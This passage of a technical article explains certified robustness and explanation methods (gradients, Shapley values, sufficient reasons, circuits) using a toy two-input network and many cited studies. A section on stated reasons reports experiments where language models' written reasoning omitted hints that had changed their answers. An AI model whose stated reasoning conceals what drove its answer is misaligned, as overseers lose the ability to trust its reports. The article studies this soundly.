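| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so it gave almost no indication of which networks would be easy to certify. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The certification results varied less there, with a standard deviation of at most 11.8 points.

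They also checked whether networks that did well on one half of the images did well on the other. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius, so the differences between networks were consistent. For the Mars images, it fell as low as 0.31, so choosing the network with the most certificates on one set of these images would be a less reliable way to find the best network for others.

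Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of between 2 and 10 points, none with a confidence interval. They conclude that many of the improvements are unconvincing because a different seed might change the result by more. That comparison is less secure than their experiment because they used networks with ordinary training and radii in a range where the mean share certified falls from 82% to 22% within 0.002. In that range, a small difference in the networks' typical stability radius would produce a large difference in the share certified. The MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested was designed for certification and had proofs at a radius of 0.4, more than 50 times as large as the radii Le and Cao used. Networks of that kind may vary less between seeds.

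The measured share also depends on how easily a network's stability can be proved. An image counts as certified only if α,β-CROWN finishes a proof within five minutes, so two equally stable networks could have different shares if one has more undecided units. Each individual proof remains valid despite the variation, but a developer who retrains a network has to verify it again, even if only the seed has changed.

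## What can count as the model's reasons

A proof that the two-input network's label is stable at (1.02, 1.00) leaves open whether that label depends on x1, on x2 or on both. Answering that question requires a definition of a reason, and researchers use at least four:

- An **attribution** is a list of numbers, one per feature, meant to say how much each feature contributed to the output. It is useful for ranking features, for example to decide which parts of a photograph to inspect first.
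- A **sufficient reason** is a set of features which, held at their present values, fixes the label whatever the other features do within a stated region. It is useful for guarantees. If a loan applicant's gender is not in the set, changing it could not have altered the decision while the features in the set stayed the same.
- The **internal computation** is what the network's units did, either as a complete activation pattern or as a smaller part called a circuit. It is useful for predicting what will happen if someone edits the network.
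- A **stated reason** is an explanation that a language model writes in words. Anyone can read it and check whether it is a good argument, even without knowing whether the model used it.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness as how well an explanation captures the model's true decision-making process. How plausible an explanation sounds does not determine whether it is faithful.

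The two-input network writes no text, so it has no stated reasons. The other kinds can be worked out by hand:

| Kind of reason | At (1.02, 1.00) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | The effect of a very small change to each input |
| Integrated gradients | (1.02, 0) | Each input's share of the rise in score along a straight line from (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (0.52, 0.50) | Each input's average effect when the inputs are added one at a time |
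| Occlusion | (0.02, 0) | The drop in score when one input is set to 0 |
| Minimal sufficient reasons | x1 alone; x2 alone | What guarantees "yes" over the whole input space |
| Activation pattern | ReLU(x1 − x2) is on | Which linear formula applies, here x1 − 0.5 |

### Four attributions for one prediction

Let F be the score, x the input (1.02, 1.00) and b the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. With b at (0, 0), the score rises by 1.02, from −0.5 at b to 0.52 at x.

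The gradient attribution for each feature i is the rate of change ∂F/∂xᵢ, and it needs no baseline. At x it is (1, 0), the same gradient that the search for a counterexample started from.

Integrated gradients use the average gradient between the baseline and the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x.

On the line from (0, 0) to (1.02, 1.00), x1 is larger than x2 everywhere after the start, so the gradient there is (1, 0). The attributions are therefore 1.02 × 1 = 1.02 for x1 and 1.00 × 0 = 0 for x2.

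Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. Starting from the baseline, one switches the features to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages the results over every possible order. For two features, the formula for x1 is

a₁ = ½ [F(x1, b2) − F(b1, b2)] + ½ [F(x1, x2) − F(b1, x2)].

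If x1 comes first, the score rises from −0.5 to 0.52, a change of 1.02. If it comes second, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.52, a change of only 0.02. The average change is 0.52. For x2, the changes are 1.00 and 0, averaging 0.50. The number of orders grows quickly with the number of features (ten features have more than 3.6 million), so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of orders.

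Occlusion removes one feature and leaves the rest in place:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ).

Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.50, so x1's attribution is 0.02. Setting x2 to 0 does not change the score, because the score depends only on the larger input.

### Why the attributions disagree

All of these numbers are calculated correctly, and the network is fully known. The attributions differ because the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Raising x2 from 0 to 1.00 raises the score by 1.00 when x1 is 0 but has no effect when x1 is 1.02.

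Occlusion tests each input only with the other present, so it gives almost no credit to either. Shapley values also count the case where the other input is absent, so they give the two inputs nearly equal credit. Integrated gradients follow a line on which x1 is always slightly larger than x2, so x1 gets credit for the whole rise of 1.02. A reader might conclude from the integrated gradients alone that the network ignores x2, or from the Shapley values alone that it uses both inputs about equally.

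If the score were x1 + x2 − 0.5 instead, neither input would affect what the other contributes. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion would all give (1.02, 1.00). The gradient would be (1, 1), which differs only because it is a rate of change and the others are amounts.

The choice of baseline also matters. In the earlier brake example, (0, 0) means both circuits have lost all pressure. An engineer might prefer to compare the car with one at a normal pressure of (1.00, 1.00). The Shapley values are then (0.02, 0), because only x1 differs from the baseline. The comparison with (0, 0) is about why the network outputs "yes" rather than "no", while the comparison with normal pressure is about why the score is 0.52 rather than 0.50.

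Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, distinguish between an attribution and its interpretation, which people tend to merge. An attribution is a mathematical description of one aspect of the model's behaviour at one input. People interpret it as a measure of "importance", and often extend that interpretation to other inputs without checking it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, gave the word "memorable" in one review an attribution of 0.48. Only 3.1% of even more positive words scored at least that high, although it would be natural to expect them all to. To cover about 90% of those words, the expected range had to run from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be informative. An attribution could therefore be calculated correctly for one sentence and still be a poor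 predictor of attributions in other sentences.

### Sufficient reasons

A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the label at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the region that has the same values as x for the features in S.

Suppose the region is the whole input space, so each input can take any value from 0 to 2. If x1 stays at 1.02, the score is at least 0.52 whatever x2 is. If x2 stays at 1.00, the score is at least 0.50 whatever x1 is. Either input alone is therefore a sufficient reason for "yes". The empty set is not, because the network labels (0, 0) "no". The two inputs together are also sufficient, but researchers usually look for a minimal set, which loses the guarantee if any input is removed.

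Three of the four attributions give x2 a value of zero, yet x2 alone guarantees the label, whatever the value of x1. These results are compatible because occlusion removes x2 while keeping x1, which is enough to preserve the output. An explanation that listed only x1 would be true, but a reader might wrongly conclude that lowering x1 would change the label.

A sufficient reason depends on the region considered as much as stability does. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) restrict the region to a ball around the input and point out that if the prediction is stable throughout the ball, the minimal sufficient reason is empty, because no feature has to stay fixed to preserve the label. At (1.02, 1.00), this holds for every L-infinity radius below 0.52. A minimal sufficient reason therefore includes a feature only if the region is large enough to contain a counterexample.

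### Freeing one feature at a time

VeriX finds a minimal sufficient reason by calling a verifier repeatedly. It starts with every feature fixed at its current value and goes through them in some order. At each step, it frees the next feature, and the verifier checks whether the label can change when that feature and those already free vary together. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX fixes the feature again and adds it to the explanation. It also keeps the counterexample, which shows one way to change the prediction.

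For the two-input network and the whole input space, the procedure takes two steps:

1. Free x1 and keep x2 at 1.00. The label is always "yes", so x1 stays free.
2. Free x2 as well. The network labels (0, 0) "no", so x2 goes into the explanation.

The procedure returns x2 alone if it starts with x1, and x1 alone if it starts with x2. The order determines which minimal set the procedure finds, and some orders lead to much larger sets than others. VeriX first frees the features whose individual changes affect the score least. For MNIST digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 5% of its range, its explanations contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 294 when the order was random.

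Many of those pixels were in the black background. The network apparently relied on the absence of white there to rule out other digits, so a sufficient reason can include blank parts of the image.

The guarantee requires only that the verifier is sound. If it returns "unknown" for a feature, VeriX adds that feature to the explanation, so the label is still guaranteed but the explanation may not be minimal. With a faster verifier that could not settle every case, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331.

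Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, which looks for parts of an image that almost always determine the label but does not prove that they do. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit, compared with 175 for VeriX, and its explanations averaged 495 pixels. Wu's team tested 100 of these explanations by keeping the chosen pixels and filling in the rest from other images, 1,000 times per digit. Only 37 preserved the label every time. This test was more demanding than VeriX's guarantee, which covers only changes of up to 5%.

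An MNIST digit requires 784 calls to the verifier, and each can be slow. FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reduces the work in three ways. It tries to free features in groups, halving any group that fails, and switches to one feature at a time once a single feature fails. It can reuse the cases into which the verifier split the previous problem. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising input in the previous search and varies only the newly freed features.

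The table gives average results for MNIST digits. The unit counts for the two larger networks are for colour images.

| Network | ReLU units | L-infinity radius | Time, one feature at a time | Time, FaVeX | Pixels in FaVeX explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 20 | 0.1 | 183 s | 21 s | 71 |
| FC-50x2 | 100 | 0.2 | 243 s | 48 s | 83 |
| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 1,165 s | 613 s | 255 |
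| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 7,980 s | 4,447 s | 457 |

The largest network still took about 74 minutes per digit, averaged over only three images. It has about 17 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model, and its designers trained it to be easy to verify.

For the two larger networks, the figures also use a weaker definition of an explanation. Under the usual definition, FaVeX took about four hours per digit on CNN-7 and returned an explanation of 452 pixels. It included each of these pixels because the verifier ran out of time without finding a counterexample, so the result did not show that any particular pixel mattered.

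The weaker definition puts undecided features in a separate group and lets them vary in later checks. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and 207 of the 457 pixels on CNN-7 had one under this definition. But a counterexample may also depend on changes to undecided features. In a small example with nine features, one feature was irrelevant under the usual definition but had a counterexample under the weaker one.

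### Circuits

Attributions and sufficient reasons depend only on the function from inputs to scores. Consider a second network:

score = ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 − 0.5

This also equals max(x1, x2) − 0.5, so it has the same attributions and sufficient reasons as the original network at every input. But it computes the score differently. At (1.02, 1.00), the original network starts with x2 and its ReLU unit adds 0.02, while the second network starts with x1 and its ReLU unit is off.

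For a small network, the activation pattern is a complete and readable account of this difference. For a network with 230,000 units, the pattern is too long to read, so researchers look for a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network's units and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. Researchers who propose a circuit claim that it produces a particular behaviour, and they usually also say what its units compute, for example that one unit detects an edge.

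Researchers can test such a claim in several ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit necessary if disabling it degrades the behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit receives values from a different input. *MechRL* (2026) also checks that a random part of the network of the same size does not work as well. Real circuits rarely pass every test completely. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

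The strictly layered version of the original two-input network has two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2). At (1.02, 1.00) they output 0.02 and 1.00. Setting the first to zero leaves a score of 0.50 and the label "yes", while setting the second to zero gives −0.48 and "no". For this prediction, the second unit is therefore necessary, and it is sufficient without the first. Its only input is x2, even though the gradient of the score with respect to x2 is zero.

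A stricter test, the interchange intervention, checks whether a circuit carries the information that determines the answer. The tester runs the network on another input, called the donor, and copies the circuit's values from that run into the run on the original input. If the circuit carries that information, the output should change to the donor's label.

With (0.30, 0.20) as the donor, copying the second unit's value of 0.20 gives a score of 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.5 = −0.28. The label becomes "no", which matches the donor's. With (0.90, 0.20) as the donor, the copied value and the resulting label are the same, but the donor's own label is "yes". The unit therefore doesn't carry the label in general, although it passed the simpler tests at (1.02, 1.00). Researchers usually report the success rate over many pairs of inputs.

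He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used this test to compare networks that behave alike. They trained 30 small networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and keep track of whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, the researchers then tried every set of hidden units and found the smallest one with a success rate above 90%. That set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

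They found similar differences between language models that had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 small, an early language model, needed three attention heads (parts that move information between words) to carry the answer. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from each other only in their random seed, needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. The number of heads depends partly on the threshold. At 95%, the five models needed two or three.

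Even within one network, more than one circuit can pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its output perfectly, and each of those had several valid interpretations. The researchers also proposed two different algorithms for XOR, and the network's internal values matched both perfectly under interchange interventions.

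Circuits may still be useful despite those results. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Different circuits may also be versions of the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of the Pythia language models in which individual components changed during training but the overall algorithm stayed the same. But passing the tests is not enough to show that a circuit is *the* circuit behind a prediction.

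### Stated reasons

Users can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and many models now write a chain of reasoning before answering. The model generates both one token at a time, like any other text. Training on correct answers and on human explanations rewards text that leads to the right answer or sounds convincing, but neither kind of training requires the text to describe the computation that produced the answer.

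Suppose someone adds a component to the two-input network that prints "yes, because both pressures are above 0.5" whenever both are. At (1.02, 1.00), this sentence correctly describes the inputs and gives a sensible reason to call the brakes safe. But it is not the network's reason, because the network also answers "yes" when one circuit has failed.

Researchers cannot easily read a large model's computation, so they test its stated reasons by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model that judges the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's judgement, a faithful explanation of the new judgement should mention that word. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model proposes an edit meant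 to change its answer, and researchers make the edit to see whether the answer changes.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the first kind of test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, the hint changed the model's answer, so it was part of the cause of the new answer. Young then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

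The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the suggestion only 53.9% of the time. Young cites earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. An explanation that leaves out a hint that changed the answer is incomplete, but one that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful in other ways.

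Another test changes the reasoning instead of the question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly and altered one step of its written reasoning. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the model still reached the right answer 96% of the time, almost always without mentioning the error, so the altered step had not determined the answer. On a set of harder reasoning problems, the model gave a wrong answer in 41% of cases, so the written steps had more influence there.

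Jia and Mu distinguish this influence from faithfulness. Even when a written step affects the answer, the text may leave out other parts of the computation that also affect it.

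## Why a stable prediction leaves the reasons free to vary

At (1.02, 1.00) the two-input network's label is stable within every L-infinity distance below 0.52. It is tempting to conclude that the network's reasons for the label are just as stable. The argument would go like this:

1. Every input in the ball gets the same label.
2. At each input, the network's reasons produce the label.
3. Therefore the network's reasons are the same at every input in the ball.

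A stable prediction does not show that the model's reasons are stable, because different reasons can produce the same label. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a high income or large savings. It may approve two similar applicants, one because of her income and the other because of his savings. If reasons fully determine the label, then two inputs with different labels must have different reasons. It does not follow that two inputs with the same label have the same reasons.

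A stable "yes" fixes only the sign of the score. The score's size, its rate of change, the inputs it depends on and the units that produce it can all still vary.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, treat stable explanations as a requirement for an explanation method, not a consequence of a stable prediction. They write that if a slight change to the input barely affects the prediction, "we would hope" that it barely affects the explanation either, but this mostly failed to hold in their experiments.

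### Two inputs 0.02 apart

The inputs (1.02, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.02) are 0.02 apart under L-infinity, and each has a stability radius of 0.52. The network gives both the same label and exactly the same score:

| | At (1.02, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Label and score | yes, 0.52 | yes, 0.52 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.02, 0) | (0, 1.02) |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | (0.52, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.52) |
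| Occlusion | (0.02, 0) | (0, 0.02) |
| Minimal sufficient reasons, whole input space | x1 alone; x2 alone | x1 alone; x2 alone |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | on | off |

The gradient and integrated gradients move entirely from x1 to x2, and the ReLU unit switches off. The Shapley values change by only 0.02, and the sufficient reasons don't change at all. So whether the reasons are stable between these two inputs depends on which kind of reason we mean.

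Whether the explanations differ also depends on how one compares them. The Shapley values barely change in size, but their top-ranked feature switches from x1 to x2, as it does for the gradient.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure an explanation's stability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input, both measured in the L2 norm, and looking for the largest ratio near the original input. Between these two inputs, the ratio is 50 for the gradient, 51 for integrated gradients and 1 for Shapley values. If the inputs are ten times closer, at (1.002, 1.000) and (1.000, 1.002), the first two ratios rise to 500 and 501, while the Shapley ratio stays at 1.

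The gradient changes where x1 equals x2, because the ReLU unit switches there. The point (1.02, 1.00) is 0.01 from this line, which it reaches at (1.01, 1.01). The label changes only at the decision boundary, which is 0.52 away. The prediction therefore stays stable over a distance 52 times as large as the gradient does, and a certificate for the label gives no information about where the gradient changes.

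### Steep slopes in a nearly constant score

The two-input network's score varies a good deal within the ball, so one might expect the reasons to settle down if the score were almost constant. Consider a classifier with a single input x:

score = 1 + 0.001 sin(10000x)

The score always lies between 0.999 and 1.001, and the label is "yes" for every x. But the slope is 10 cos(10000x), which ranges from −10 to 10, and increasing x by about 0.0003 can take it from 10 to −10. Under gradient attribution, x would therefore be strong evidence for "yes" at one input and strong evidence against it at another, nearly identical input.

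A smaller wave can be just as steep if its frequency is higher. The score 1 + 0.000001 sin(10000000x) varies by a thousandth as much, but its slope still ranges from −10 to 10. So limiting how much the score varies doesn't limit its slope, unless the score can't vary at all.

A ReLU network cannot compute a sine wave exactly, but it can compute a zigzag with the same property. A layer of two ReLU units can fold an interval in half, and each further layer like it doubles the number of straight pieces. Fourteen layers divide the range from 0 to 2 into 16,384 pieces. If the slopes alternate between 10 and −10, the score varies by only about 0.0012.

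### A constant gradient with an unstable label

A prediction can also change while the gradient stays the same. Suppose a network's score is x1 + x2 − 1, and positive scores again mean "yes". The gradient is (1, 1) at every input. At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 0.01, so the label is "yes". Lowering each coordinate by 0.005 brings the score to zero, and the label changes to "no".

Integrated gradients from (0, 0) are almost as steady, moving only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.505, 0.495) when the label changes. A gradient of (1, 1) can occur with either label, because it measures how the score responds to changes in the input, not how far the score is above zero.

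Together with the two-input network, this linear network shows that every combination is possible, even within the same L-infinity distance of 0.02:

| | Gradient stays the same | Gradient changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Label stays the same** | x1 + x2 − 1 at (1.02, 1.00) | max(x1, x2) − 0.5 at (1.02, 1.00) |
| **Label changes** | x1 + x2 − 1 at (0.51, 0.50) | max(x1, x2) − 0.5 at (0.51, 0.50) |

A test of the label and a test of the gradient therefore cannot replace each other.

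### Why the sufficient reason is empty in a stable ball

Sufficient reasons are more closely connected to stability. If no features are held fixed, the condition for a sufficient reason within ε requires every input in the ball to have the same label as x, which is the definition of local prediction stability.

The empty set is therefore a sufficient reason within ε exactly when the prediction is stable within ε. It is then the only minimal sufficient reason, because removing all the features from any other set still leaves a sufficient one. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* defines a set of features as a "robust explanation" if the prediction is locally stable when only the other features can vary.

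For this kind of reason, a stable prediction does imply a stable reason, but only because the reason is empty and so contains nothing that could change. With ε at 0.1, the two-input network's minimal sufficient reason is empty at (1.02, 1.00) and at every input less than 0.42 away.

Researchers call sufficient reasons within a ball distance-restricted explanations, and they interpret the empty case in different ways. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) describe such an explanation as sufficient for the model not to have an adversarial example. It therefore identifies which features must stay fixed to rule out a counterexample. If the prediction is stable, no features need to stay fixed, so the empty explanation shows that the prediction is stable but not why the label is "yes". One of their algorithms first searches for a counterexample with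 every feature free, and returns the empty set if there isn't one.

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values can be changed, within the ball, to get a different label. Every minimal sufficient reason contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. Removing any feature from the reason would leave it with no feature from at least one contrastive explanation.

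In the two-input network with ε at 0.6, the label changes only if both inputs fall, so the only contrastive explanation is the pair x1 and x2. The minimal sufficient reasons are x1 alone and x2 alone, and each contains one feature from that pair. With ε at 0.5 there are no contrastive explanations, so even the empty set meets the requirement. In that case, Izza and Marques-Silva's algorithm reports that ε is too small and stops.

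A larger ε gives a different answer for the same prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier with three features that outputs 1 if x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3. They explain its output at (1, 1, 1) for an L1 radius of 1 and for no limit at all. The formula also gives the answers for other radii:

| L1 radius | Minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | empty |
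| More than 0.5, up to 2 | x1 |
| More than 2 | x1, x2 and x3 |

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports a similar effect on a heart disease dataset. With ε at 0.1, the sufficient reasons contained 29.1% of the features on average. When the continuous features could take any value in the range found in the training data, the average rose to 61.2%.

Researchers often use small balls to make the calculation feasible. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes distance restriction as a trade-off that gives up global validity for a definition that existing stability-checking tools can handle. Huang and Marques-Silva used it to explain aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, when earlier methods could handle only a few tens. The calculations took longer with ε at 0.1 than at 0.05, so the explanations that are quickest to compute are also the most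 likely to be empty.

The term "irrelevant" can make an empty reason sound more significant than it is. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature irrelevant if it can vary within the region without affecting the prediction. When a proof succeeds with no features fixed, all of them are irrelevant in this sense. Both inputs of the two-input network are irrelevant within 0.1 of (1.02, 1.00), even though the network outputs "yes" only if at least one of them is above 0.5.

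Boumazouza and colleagues also warn that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together. Over the whole input space, x1 and x2 are such a pair.

### Whether the model or the method is unstable

One could object that the two-point comparison reveals a fault in the explanation methods. Integrated gradients changed by 1.02 per feature while Shapley values changed by 0.02, so perhaps the network's reasons were stable and integrated gradients described them badly.

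In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a claim about stability means little unless it names the method. They compare leaving out the method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test. Their evidence comes from three image classifiers trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. They first trained each network with most of its layers frozen, then unfroze some layers and continued training.

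For each image, they used two attribution methods to highlight the areas that mattered before and after the second stage. They included only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the average overlap, where 1 means that the highlighted area did not change:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
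| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The network with the most stable explanations is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, although Elangovan and Ting describe the change as a complete reversal. The difference between methods was larger for some diseases, such as COVID-19, where InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 under LayerCAM and 0.404 under Grad-CAM++.

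Local stability concerns changes to the input while the weights stay fixed. Elangovan and Ting instead changed the weights and kept the image the same, so their experiment does not measure how explanations vary between nearby images. Their main point still applies to local stability, since the two-input network's explanations are stable under one method and unstable under another.

The instability may come partly from the network as well as from the attribution method. In a ReLU network, the gradient can change only if the activation pattern changes. The function max(x1, x2) − 0.5 has the gradient (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second. Every ReLU network that computes this function must therefore have at least one unit that switches between the two inputs, whether or not anyone computes an attribution.

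Some methods add instability of their own. Suppose software estimates the Shapley values at (1.02, 1.00) from randomly chosen orders of the two inputs. With a single order, x1's value is either 1.02 or 0.02. With 100 orders, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05, more than the true difference of 0.02 between x1 and x2, so the ranking can change from one run to the next. Running the method twice on the same input reveals this variation, which comes from the random choice of orders rather than from the network.

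Elangovan and Ting partly accept the reply that different methods will naturally disagree because they measure different things. They say this is why a result from one method cannot establish stability in general. But they also take the changes in their attribution maps as a sign that the networks' internal representations had reorganised. By their own standard, that conclusion needs more evidence, because it relies on maps whose stability depends on the method. Direct measurements of the internal units would be better evidence.

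### Whether a flat region contains reasons

Another objection is that gradients can change but this doesn't matter, because if nothing in the ball affects the label, there are no reasons inside the ball, and so nothing that could be unstable.

This is a good reply to the sine example. At x = 0 the slope is 10, so we would predict from the slope that raising x by 0.1 raises the score by 1, but the score rises by only about 0.0008. The label is "yes" because of the constant 1 in the formula. The slope correctly describes the small sine term added to that constant, but it doesn't help explain the label.

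The reply is weaker for the two-input network, where the score can vary while the label stays constant. Within 0.1 of (1.02, 1.00), the score ranges from 0.42 to 0.62, and a different input controls it on each side of the line x1 = x2.

Even an exactly constant score does not settle the matter. Suppose the network ignores any increase in the larger input above 0.8:

score = min(max(x1, x2), 0.8) − 0.5

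The score is 0.30 and the gradient is (0, 0) at every input within 0.2 of (1.02, 1.00). But integrated gradients change from (0.80, 0) at (1.02, 1.00) to (0, 0.80) at (1.00, 1.02). They can change within this ball because they compare each input with (0, 0), which is far outside it and gets the label "no". People who ask why the label is "yes" usually have a comparison like this in mind, so the question can still be meaningful where the score is flat.

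A critic could argue that the jump reflects the path that integrated gradients follow. The Shapley values from the same baseline support that view, since they are (0.40, 0.40) at both inputs. So there can be reasons for a prediction in a flat region, but whether they are stable depends on how one defines them.

### When an explanation should change

An unstable explanation is not always a defect. Zhou and colleagues show this with a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test in their tree is whether the second feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 therefore go down different branches, which may use entirely different features.

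Suppose one branch of the tree checks only income and the other checks only savings. A loan applicant who would pass both checks gets the label "yes" on either side of the threshold, but for different reasons. An explanation that gave income as the reason on both sides would be stable but wrong on the savings side. If a faithful explanation reports what the model computes, it has to change when the computation does.

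Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that explanations should be stable because people use them beyond the input they describe. An explanation that stays roughly the same nearby can serve as a simple substitute for the model in that area. The gradient at (1.02, 1.00) fails as a substitute, which is why the one-step gradient search missed the counterexample.

Which of these considerations matters more depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss an image classifier that relies partly on the object in a picture and partly on background noise, whose effect varies from image to image. A developer looking for faults needs to know about the noise, but someone using the classifier to learn about the objects needs to know which features it relies on consistently. An explanation for the second purpose may have to be more stable than the model itself, and so leave out part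 of what the model computes.

An explanation of a small model can be both stable and faithful if it describes a region instead of a point. "The larger of the two inputs is above 0.5" is true at (1.02, 1.00), at (1.00, 1.02) and throughout the stable ball, and it correctly states the rule the network follows. For the tree, the equivalent is "income if the second feature is 3 or less, savings otherwise". But such descriptions get longer as the number of regions grows, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the most correct explanation, a complete trace of the computation, is arguably the hardest to understand.

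## Experiments in which the label held and the explanation changed

The two-input network shows that an explanation can change while the label stays the same, but not how often this happens in larger models. To find out, researchers change an input slightly, keep the cases where the label stays the same, and compare the explanations before and after. The results depend heavily on how they measure the difference between explanations.

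### Measuring the change in an explanation

Some measures treat an explanation as a list of numbers and calculate how far it moves. The local Lipschitz ratio, used above for the two-input network, is

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the explanation at x and the bars stand for L2 size. Most explanation methods have no usable gradient of their own, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the nearby x′ with the largest ratio using an optimiser that needs only the method's outputs. They set no general limit for an acceptable ratio and use it to compare methods with each other.

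At (1.02, 1.00), the largest ratio of gradient change to input change is about 100, reached just across the line x1 = x2. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the average change in an explanation under ordinary disturbances such as small random noise. Its Explanation Reliability Index is 1 / (1 + average change), so a perfectly stable explanation scores 1. If each input shifts at random by up to 0.02, the gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 12.5% of cases. The index is then 0.85 using L2 distance, so the gradient looks fairly stable on average despite its large worst-case ratio.

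Both figures also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the score by ten changes no labels, but it raises the ratio to 1,000 and lowers the index to 0.36. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, use percentage changes, which removes this problem. Their relative input stability is the largest value of

‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖,

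where the inner divisions apply to each feature separately. A higher value means a less stable explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose two versions with other denominators. Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the outputs of the hidden units, and relative output stability uses the change in the scores. They argue that an explanation should change when the network behaves differently, even if the label is the same, so it is unfair to compare the change in the explanation only with the change in the input.

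The choice of denominator matters a lot in the two-input network. Between (1.02, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.02), the Shapley values change by 5.5% overall:

| Compared with | Change | Ratio for the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | 2.8% | 2.0 |
| The hidden units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2) | 100% | 0.055 |
| The score | 0 | Depends on the minimum denominator |

The score is the same at both inputs, so the formula for output stability would divide by zero. Agarwal and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for the denominator, but the result then depends on that minimum. It is 5.5 for a minimum of 0.01 and 555 for 0.0001. The percentage formula is also undefined when an original attribution is zero, as one of the gradient attributions is here.

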